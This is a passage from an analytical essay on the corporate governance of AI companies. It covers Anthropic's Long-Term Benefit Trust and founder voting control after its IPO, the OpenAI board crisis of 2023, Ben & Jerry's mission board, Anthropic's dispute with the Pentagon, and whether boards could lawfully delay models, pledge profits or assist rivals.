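Anthropic's seven co-founders control the general shareholder vote through a holding company that owns one special share. The share always carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Trust's share has no expiry date.

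The trustees nominate the seventh director, but they need the consent of the nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control, to appoint or remove that person. If the board approved the release of the model that could guide an amateur through an attack on a city's water supply, and the trustees wanted to stop it, they could replace the three directors they elect on their own. If the replacements voted to hold the model back and the shareholders' three directors voted to release it, the seventh director would cast the deciding vote.

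The founders cannot install an ally in that seat on their own, because the Trust makes the nomination. Each side can block the other's candidate, which might leave the seat empty. If Anthropic has kept its old rule for tied votes, an empty seat would favour whichever side the chief executive was on.

The same seat also protects the company's status as a PBC. The founders' 50.1% would win a shareholder vote to give it up, unless the charter requires a larger majority than the statute does. But the board would have to propose the change first, so the founders would need a fourth director to join the three they can elect. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus kept the 4–3 division of seats and the extra approval for one of the Trust's four.

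In the filing, Anthropic warns public shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Unlike the directors of most PBCs, its directors therefore have little reason to fear that outside investors will vote them out, and need to worry only about the trustees and the founders.

The founders have mixed incentives. They chose the mission, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. But each owned about 240 million ordinary shares at the time of the filing, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Even after giving away 80%, a founder would still hold shares worth about $4 billion. Two founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board, and section 365(c) lets them keep the safe harbour despite their shares.

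### Who can overrule the trustees?

The trustees' power also depends on who can take it away. In 2023, Morley and his colleagues described three ways to change the Trust. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement, which the designers called a "failsafe" that protected shareholders' interests. The required majority would grow over time, since the company expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience.

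Stein-Perlman argued on AI Lab Watch in 2024 that this failsafe might leave the Trust powerless. Anthropic had not disclosed how large a majority the failsafe required, and he feared that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough stock to reach it. He added that the threat of a vote could be enough to stop the trustees from doing anything shareholders disliked.

He then obtained the charter, which contained the voting thresholds. Shareholders could approve a change to the Trust's rights with 85% of the general votes, excluding the Trust's own. The other route required separate approval from the founders, holders of half of the earliest preferred stock, and holders of three-quarters of the votes attached to the other preferred stock. As he explained in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, three-quarters of the board also had to agree. Once the Trust had elected three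 of the five directors, the other two would make up 40% of the board, so they could not change the charter against the wishes of the Trust's directors.

This partly answered his criticism, but Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, a separate document that might give shareholders another way to overrule the trustees. The question was still open in October 2026. Loops found nothing in the latest charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the agreement, which was still secret.

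Fried and Reiter, by contrast, object to both OpenAI and Anthropic because each company raises billions from investors who want profit and then lets "self-appointed" guardians decide how much of it to sacrifice. They consider Anthropic's arrangement safer because a supermajority of investors can end it. In their view, this "kill switch" makes a destructive fight between guardians and investors less likely, while guardians whom nobody can remove may harm both the investors and the mission they are meant to protect.

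Fried and Reiter largely agree with Stein-Perlman about how the override works. Trustees have a reason not to provoke shareholders who can abolish the Trust. Fried and Reiter welcome that restraint, and they have a good case for ordinary disagreements, since trustees are unelected and can be wrong. But Anthropic created the Trust for extreme events. If preventing a disaster would cost shareholders $100 billion, they would have a very strong reason to use the override just when the public most needed the trustees to stand firm. A high threshold for using the override reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

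The stock market listing seems to have changed who can use the override. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of stock that has no economic rights and votes only on "certain limited matters". A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

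If Mowshowitz is right, Fried and Reiter's defence no longer fits the company well. The override was supposed to reassure outside investors, who would now have to hope that the founders and employees would use it on their behalf. There is also less reason for Stein-Perlman's fear about Amazon and Google, because their stock generally carries no votes. The trustees now depend on people inside the company. Employees who had seen for themselves that a model was dangerous might side with the trustees, though those who also own ordinary shares would have a financial reason not to.

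### What Anthropic told investors about profit

Investors could read about most of this before they bought. The registration took effect on 18 November 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) pricing announcement. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that trading began on Nasdaq the next day, after the offering raised a record $81.3 billion.

The company describes its governance as "novel" on the cover of the filing and refers buyers to risk factors about it. It says it created the Trust to help ensure that management "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". Anyone who bought shares after reading that would struggle to claim they had expected a board devoted to shareholders alone.

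The disclosure does not, however, let the directors ignore shareholders. The word "balances" gives investors very little idea of how much profit they might lose. An investor who expected the directors to give up 1% of the company's value for safety could find support in that word, and so could one who expected them to give up half.

Mowshowitz thinks the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He reads the filing as ruling out Anthropic slowing frontier development on its own, although the company will accept outside evaluators. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build better AI. Such a claim would not prevent the board from stopping that work later, but the directors would have to weigh the loss of something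 the company had told investors it needed to compete.

Anthropic is blunter about danger in its S-1 filing, where it warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. The company might then have to pay for the damage itself, so its directors have a commercial reason for caution as well as a humanitarian one.

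Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The shares have the same claim on profits as everyone else's, so the gift reduces other shareholders' stakes in the company. A PBC's directors can openly defend a gift of that size, which an ordinary board would struggle to do, though the public's gain depends on how the fund spends the money.

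### How much leeway is left?

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic had by then faced limited versions of that test in its dispute with the Pentagon and its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Kreps expects competition, especially from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, to put pressure on the company's safeguards. The balancing requirement would not stop the directors from weakening those safeguards, since they could reason that customers would otherwise switch to a less careful developer.

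Kreps also worries that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe whatever they are building is good for humanity, and so may not ask the right questions about public benefit. Anthropic's structure offers limited protection against this. The trustees' lack of a financial stake should make them less likely to favour profit, but it does not make them better at judging whether a model is safe. By late October the four serving trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". But the trustees can ask for expert help, and they do not need to be AI researchers to notice if directors ignore the company's safety staff.

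The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis doubts that the trustees can do much about individual decisions. He told Ortutay that they cannot run the company, and that if they disagree with the directors, "they may not be able to remove a majority". The terms of the seventh seat support his view. The trustees can still influence directors who want to keep their seats, but a release can happen much faster than a change of board.

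Gadinis puts more hope in the stock market listing itself. He expects investors to ask many questions and the company to answer them, both because it wants their trust and because securities law requires some disclosure. This should produce better information about Anthropic's finances and risks. It is less likely to reveal how the board weighs profit against humanity's interests, a subject on which Dorff found other listed PBCs vague. Shareholders will also mostly ask why the company is not earning more.

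## What happened when boards put a mission ahead of investors?

Boards that put a mission ahead of investors have met their strongest resistance outside court. OpenAI's staff forced its board to back down within five days, Unilever reversed a decision by the directors of its subsidiary Ben & Jerry's, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing its terms. The law gave each board considerable freedom to sacrifice profit, and no court ordered any of them to put investors first.

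### OpenAI dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023 the directors of a nonprofit still ran OpenAI's business, and they apparently owed its investors nothing. Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit company and had committed up to $13 billion to it. On 17 November the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director, and announced that he had been "not consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the decision only moments before the public did, according to Fried and Reiter.

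Four of the six directors had turned against Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The company's executives pressed them to change their minds. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". A director answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in October 2025 that Toner had said something like this, perhaps even more bluntly (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

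Toner was probably right about the law. If the directors' only obligation was to see that AI benefited humanity, they could have had a duty to close a company that endangered humanity. Sutskever disagreed with her about the situation more than about the duty. He said he too could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no.

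On Sunday the board appointed a new interim chief executive and told employees that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, who had resigned in protest. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. On Wednesday the board gave in, and D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat.

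Microsoft had no vote on the board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never demanded Altman's return but had made plans to hire him and his colleagues if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that Microsoft applied considerable pressure in private. The job offers probably mattered more than anything Nadella said to the directors, because they let the staff leave together and continue their work. Although the board had the legal power to run OpenAI without Altman, it needed employees to do so.

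Investors came close to losing almost everything, but in the end they lost little. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion.

### Why did the board do it?

The directors' later testimony about the firing was mostly about Altman's honesty, although early press reports had described cautious directors trying to stop him from rushing out products at the expense of safety. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported from the trial that Toner spoke of a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

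Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting his executives against one another. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and he had not checked it with the other people it concerned. He called the process "rushed", blamed the board's inexperience, and said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

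The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the directors who took over. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and did not expect the firing to destabilise the company. Fortune (2024) reported the firm's conclusion that the old board was free to fire Altman, but that nothing he had done obliged it to. OpenAI released only a summary, and the new directors had an interest in restoring calm, but the finding about safety fits what Toner and Sutskever said under oath.

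However, honesty and safety are hard to separate in an AI company, because a board that cannot believe its chief executive has no reliable way to judge whether a model is dangerous. McCauley testified that she had seen the nonprofit as "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this depended on managers keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

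The firing was therefore probably not a humanity-serving action in the sense used here, because the directors did not foresee a large cost to investors. Their refusal to reverse it over the weekend comes much closer to being one, because by then executives had warned them that OpenAI would collapse.

That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic. The merger would have put a rival's leaders in charge of the combined company, including a business in which Microsoft had invested billions. According to Sutskever, he was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive, and Toner seemed the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

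### Ben & Jerry's ends a licence

Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont company and not a public benefit corporation. Vermont law requires directors to act in what they reasonably believe to be the best interests of the corporation, a vaguer duty than Delaware's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board on which nine of the eleven directors would choose their own successors and could not be removed by Unilever. Those nine were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

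The two sides kept their quarrels private for about twenty years. The directors say that in 2008 they talked Unilever out of closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, a closure they thought would have devastated the local economy.

In July 2021, at the directors' insistence and over Unilever's objections, the company announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors objected to sales in the occupied West Bank. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they are, so ending those sales meant ending Zinger's whole business.

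Zinger sued, and at least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's shares. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names, so the directors failed to end the sales.

Fried and Reiter also count among the harms a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value and the exit of its chief executive. These are weaker evidence, because Unilever reported disappointing results at about the same time as the announcement, and a headline they cite attributes the share price fall to rising commodity prices. Another links the chief executive's exit to a "GSK debacle", a failed attempt to buy the drug company's consumer business. Fried has also disclosed serving as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one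 of the disputes in the paper.

The paper argues that the directors went beyond their mission, which was supposed to be nonpartisan and covered matters such as sustainable farming and philanthropy. The directors could cite the company's articles of incorporation, which mentioned eliminating injustices in "our local, national and international communities". A mission as broad as OpenAI's or Anthropic's would leave even more room for this kind of argument.

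The directors sued Unilever for giving Zinger the rights and won some concessions in a settlement that December. Unilever promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and later set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. It also agreed to give $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, but could reject her choices on reasonable grounds. It rejected her first choices, an arbitrator upheld the rejection, and the directors sued again in 2024.

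Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent limited directors to nine years of service, which forced out Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) gives a more favourable account. It found that the directors' control of the board had been "surprisingly resilient" in protecting the mission, and much more effective than contractual promises. That was a fair judgment of the first 25 years, though it came before Magnum's new rules. But the directors controlled only what the brand stood for, not the business behind it, so Unilever could transfer the Israeli rights to Zinger without their consent, and they could only sue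 afterwards.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's directors have to balance profit against the public's interests, so the law permitted them to turn down a customer for the public's sake but did not require it. The company's contracts barred national security customers from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the next steps, drawing on a later court opinion:

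- On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

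The contract was small by Anthropic's standards. AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026) puts the company's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon at $200 million. Two weeks before the refusal, Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, so the contract was worth about 0.05% of the company. The indirect losses could be much larger, since the label also keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the department. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and says customers may delay or decide against buying its products, or demand extra contractual protection.

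The refusal also has a plausible commercial explanation. Anthropic markets itself as a careful developer, and its researchers could find other jobs as easily as OpenAI's could. Giving in might have cost the company more than $200 million if it had driven away a few key researchers or some large customers. The board of an ordinary Delaware corporation could have recorded that reason in its minutes. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's directors thought this way, and Bot Mutiny's chronology mentions Amodei and the company but no board vote.

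No shareholder appears to have sued over the refusal. While the company was private, a suit over how its directors balanced the three interests would have required plaintiffs holding 2% of the shares, worth $7.6 billion at the February valuation. Investors also had little to complain about, because the company's value had risen to well over $1 trillion at the price set for the November listing. Many things contributed to that rise, so it does not show that the refusal paid for itself, but the refusal plainly did not ruin investors.

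The litigation is between Anthropic and the government and does not concern directors' duties. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a parallel supply chain risk designation, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's position, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

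On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases.

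### A model held back for two months

The first of the four test decisions is to hold back a finished model for six months. Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026, when it cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations, to help secure their software. About two months later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

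How much revenue Anthropic gave up is unknown, as is how much harm it prevented. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was less clear that Mythos was much better at finding them in practice.

Commercial motives could also explain this decision. If criminals had used the model for a wave of break-ins, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and frightened customers. The restricted programme also introduced the model to organisations that might later buy more from the company. Nobody seems to have sued over the delay. The episode is good evidence that a PBC's board can briefly hold back a model without trouble from shareholders, but an ordinary board could probably have done the same.

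### Too little or too much?

Many scholars expect directors with a public mission to do too little for it. The underlying argument, which Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), is that directors of an ordinary company will favour shareholders whenever interests conflict, because investors appoint them and their pay often depends on the share price. Having a nonprofit or a trust choose the directors removes the first incentive. But Tallarita argued soon after the OpenAI crisis that it would be hard for even creative structures to restrain the profit motive, because AI companies need so much investment.

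*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes a similar argument about staff. As Fried and Reiter summarise it, employees paid in shares are "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the mission, and a drift towards profit may be inevitable. Hart and Zingales had used "amoral drift" for a similar tendency in the stock market.

Fried and Reiter accept this danger but warn of an opposite one. A goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to reward directors for reaching it, and directors who choose their own successors are accountable to nobody. Such directors may therefore do something that costs investors a great deal and also defeats its own purpose, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They doubt that the crisis at either Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI would have happened if people with money at risk had appointed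 the directors.

Their argument is strongest on Ben & Jerry's, where the directors plainly got the opposite of what they wanted. On OpenAI, they point out that Altman stayed while most of the directors who had challenged him left. They add that Sutskever and Murati, who reportedly cared most about safety, later left to found competing companies. But Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, so he might well have gone anyway.

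Other evidence suggests that OpenAI did become less cautious. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that it dissolved two of its safety teams in 2024 and that the new directors had less safety experience than their predecessors. If the failed firing led to those changes, the old board went too far. But the new directors may also be failing to do enough if they allow the company to drop its safety teams.

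The crisis of November 2023 fits both theories. The directors took a drastic step without foreseeing its consequences, as Fried and Reiter would expect. Employees who stood to gain from the company's success then made them retreat, as one would expect from the Harvard note. We can't tell from the letter how many of the 700 were protecting their shares. Some were surely loyal to Altman, and others may have thought the mission needed a functioning OpenAI. Sutskever said he signed to save the company and was not worried about his own stake.

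The two camps also disagree less about the near future than their slogans suggest. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's present directors are more likely to be tempted by profit than to wreck the company. Holding OpenAI back would achieve less now that rivals have caught up, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The Foundation also shares in the profits. Fried and Reiter worry about overreach mainly in the long run, since nobody in 2000 could have guessed what the Ben & Jerry's board would be fighting about two decades later.

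### How much can so few cases prove?

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with independent guardians of a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. They exclude Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling charities depend on the companies' profits. At two of the three, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, investors had no agreed way to dismiss the guardians, and both companies went through a public crisis.

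Chance could easily explain why both companies had a crisis. If such an arrangement carried a one-in-four risk of a crisis, and the companies' fates were independent, both would have one about 6% of the time. If the risk were one in two, both would have one 25% of the time. The evidence therefore rules out only the view that a crisis is very unlikely. The result also depends on when the companies are studied, since Ben & Jerry's would have counted as a success in 2020.

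The public cases are also a biased sample. Boards that do too much end up in lawsuits and newspapers, but a board's decision to approve a risky release for the revenue leaves almost no trace. Outsiders know that OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a model to be delayed, because the committee's chair said so at a trial. They don't know how often it could have asked for a delay and didn't. Counting public disasters therefore makes overreach look more common, relative to timidity, than it is.

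Neither Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon nor its delay of Mythos Preview in 2026 showed whether its trustees could make unwilling founders and employees accept a substantial sacrifice. The company has stood by its refusal despite the Pentagon's response, which is some evidence against the view that companies always put profit first. But its managers apparently wanted to refuse, and the direct cost was a tiny fraction of the company's value.

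## Could a board lawfully halt, give away or destroy its AI for humanity's sake?

The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could lawfully do so in many cases. Its directors could hold back a finished model for humanity's sake. They could probably also pledge future profits or stop frontier development, provided they studied the decision, had no conflict of interest and weighed the shareholders' loss. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company would breach their duties if they made the same sacrifices and admitted that shareholders would gain nothing. OpenAI's directors have the most freedom, because on safety issues they must not weigh shareholders' losses at all. But none of these boards can dissolve its company without shareholder approval, and PBC status does not release a company from debts, contracts or federal law.

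### Four decisions, three sets of rules

No court has ruled on any of the four test decisions. In the table, "settled" means a statute or a line of court decisions states the rule directly. "Inferred" means the verdict extends a rule to facts no judge has considered. Every verdict assumes the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest and say openly that they expect shareholders to lose.

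| Decision | Ordinary Delaware company | Standard PBC | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back a finished model for six months | Unlawful (settled rule, rarely applied to everyday decisions) | Lawful (settled) | Lawful, and a duty if it best serves the Mission (inferred) |
| Pledge half of all future profits | Unlawful (inferred) | Probably lawful (inferred) | Probably lawful (inferred) |
| Stop frontier development and assist a rival | Unlawful (inferred) | Stopping is probably lawful; assisting depends on the terms (inferred) | Probably lawful, and perhaps a duty (inferred) |
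| Delete the weights | Unlawful (inferred) | Lawful only in an extreme case (inferred) | Lawful if the Mission calls for it (inferred) |
| Dissolve the company | Needs a shareholder vote (settled) | Needs a shareholder vote (settled) | Needs a shareholder vote (settled) |

The first column looks harsher than it would be in practice, because judges seldom question a board's honest belief that a decision will pay off for shareholders in the long run.

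### Holding back a finished model

A standard PBC's board has its strongest legal protection when it delays a release. Section 365(b) protects informed and disinterested decisions about how to balance the three interests, and choosing whether to release now or in six months is a decision of that kind. The MPower ruling concerned a financing, but the statute does not limit the protection to financings.

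At OpenAI, the safety clause can turn this permission into a duty. If the directors conclude that delaying a model best serves humanity, they have no lawful reason to release it.

However, the company's customers have not agreed to let its directors balance competing interests. If the company promises a cloud provider the model by March and delivers it in September, it may owe damages, and the board's good motives are no defence.

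American securities law does not require a listed company to announce every important decision at once, but the company may not mislead investors in the meantime. Investors may have a fraud claim if the chief executive assures them of a March launch after the board has voted to wait until September. Directors who sell shares before the news is public may be guilty of insider trading. A PBC's board at least has no legal reason to hide why it is waiting.

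### Pledging future profits

Lawyers have studied the profit pledge more closely than the other decisions. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies bind themselves in advance to donate part of any extraordinary profits, meaning annual profits of roughly 1% or more of the world's economic output. A company that never earned that much would owe little or nothing.

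In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested rates that work like income tax brackets. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would owe about $24 billion in the second bracket and $464 billion in the third, or $488 billion in total.

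O'Keefe and colleagues start their legal argument from Delaware's rule that a corporate gift must be reasonable in size. Judges use the tax deduction limit for such gifts as a guide, and that limit has risen from 5% to 10% of a company's income. In the Delaware case *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the parties disagreed about whether gifts to a museum came to 7% of the company's net income or to between 15% and 17%. The court approved the gifts without deciding which figure was right. The researchers found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporation's gift.

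They then argue that judges should assess a pledge by its expected cost on the day the company signs it. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion from 2060 onwards, and would then owe $488 billion a year for ever. They take 10% off for each year of waiting and put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion. Either sum is modest for a large technology company, which would gain goodwill from staff, customers and governments in return.

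They compare the pledge to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. Nobody thinks the grant was unlawful because it turned out to be worth so much. The comparison works well for timing, since both commitments are made before anyone knows how much they will be worth. It is weaker on purpose, because a company grants options in return for work. A judge would still have to believe that the goodwill the company gained was worth the price of the pledge.

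The argument is persuasive for a company that signs early, but it weakens as the windfall gets closer. Suppose a company today has a one-in-five chance of owing the same $488 billion a year, starting in ten years. The expected cost is about $414 billion, which no judge would treat as an ordinary donation. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a court might depart from precedent because the contract is so novel.

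Their reasoning also counts against the test decision, a pledge of half of all future profits, because no unlikely trigger keeps the pledge's expected cost low. An ordinary board could not defend the pledge as a reasonable gift, but a PBC's board probably could if it had a serious account of the good the money would do and had considered a smaller pledge.

A judge may find a conflict of interest if the money goes to a charity that employs one of the directors, though O'Keefe and colleagues report that courts have not treated a seat on a charity's board as a benefit to the director. Conflicted directors can hand the decision to others. Greco and Guarnera explain that section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, as amended in 2025, generally protects a deal that a committee of disinterested directors approves in good faith and without gross negligence. The section applies to both ordinary companies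 and PBCs, but it would not help an ordinary board that had admitted to sacrificing shareholders' money.

A pledge of OpenAI's profits appears to be a financial matter, on which the directors balance the usual three interests. But they might argue that it is a safety issue, because a company that keeps less of its profits has less reason to rush. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made this argument when it defended the company's old cap on investors' returns partly as a way to avoid an incentive to deploy "something potentially catastrophically dangerous". If a court agreed that the pledge was a safety issue, the directors would have to disregard the cost to shareholders.

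Critics of the Windfall Clause have mostly doubted that a company would keep the promise. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike pointed out that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape it. If the drafters had $10 million to protect a $10 trillion windfall, the company could outspend them a million to one. Leike doubted that any legal case had tested a ratio much above a thousand to one. One reader replied that extra legal spending eventually stops helping, which is surely right, but a company would need to spend far less than trillions to find a loophole.

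*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student about English law, describes a cheaper way for a company to escape a promise to give away profits. Suppose the company owes 10% of its profits above some level, and there is a 30% chance that a court would make it pay in full. Breaking the promise would then cost it an average of 3% of those profits, plus legal fees. The company could also sell its technology to an innocent buyer just before the windfall arrived. The post suggests promising shares instead of money, because English courts are more willing to enforce a promise of something unique.

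This criticism is more serious for an ordinary company, whose directors would have to ask whether their duty to shareholders required them to look for a way out of a pledge. A company that has already handed over shares has no promise left to break. Anthropic's gift of about 5% of its stock to its Public Benefit Fund is therefore more dependable than a pledge of the same size, though it is a much smaller commitment than the test decision.

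*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that if the chief executive chooses which causes get the money, the clause turns the profits of millions of investors into one person's political power, which gives rivals even more reason to race. A commenter answered that the original report has an independent trust distribute the money. The author replied that no company had set up such a trust, and that managers would have a lot of say over its design. Naming the beneficiaries in the contract would answer most of this objection.

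### Stopping and assisting a rival

An ordinary board can stop frontier development if it thinks the research costs more than it will earn. It can even help a rival in return for payment. For example, a company that has fallen behind might trade its engineers and model weights for a tenth of the leader's shares, and its shareholders might profit greatly from the deal. But an ordinary board cannot defend giving the same things away for nothing.

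OpenAI has promised something close to the test decision. In its 2018 statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter, the company worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

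Almost every term in this promise leaves room for argument. OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and it may decide that none is. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a system meets its test for AGI, which is outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". The rival must also come close to AGI before OpenAI does. If OpenAI gave a competitor a 60% chance of success within two years and itself a 70% chance, it could say that it was ahead and that the promise did not apply.

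The OpenAI Charter also states that the organisation's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". That was a fair description of a nonprofit's directors, but it does not describe the PBC's directors, who on most matters have to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests.

Whether the promise binds the PBC depends on who tries to enforce it. Not For Private Gain points out that it would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it is not there, so a shareholder could not sue on it directly. The attorneys general have a better claim because they made the OpenAI Charter a condition of the restructuring, and a lawyer in Delaware's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got". The agreement with the California Attorney General requires the PBC to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use", while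 the terms reported by Delaware News commit the company to using those principles to carry out its mission. Delaware's wording gives a court more to enforce, though a judge might hesitate to order a company to assist a competitor on the basis of a principle.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI still intends to keep its promise to step aside for a safety-conscious competitor. In April 2026 the company published Altman (2026), *Our principles*, a new statement by its chief executive, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the 2018 document was still on OpenAI's website in June. In September Not For Private Gain asked the company whether it remained committed and what it had done to prepare. The safest reading is that the obligation to the two states survives, because a blog post cannot amend an agreement with an attorney general, but nobody should count on OpenAI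 to invoke the promise unprompted.

Even without the promise, the safety clause might lead OpenAI to stop competing. If its directors concluded that humanity would be safer with one careful leader than with two racing companies, they would have to ignore what shareholders would lose if OpenAI stood aside. Not For Private Gain argues that in some circumstances the mission might require OpenAI not to compete.

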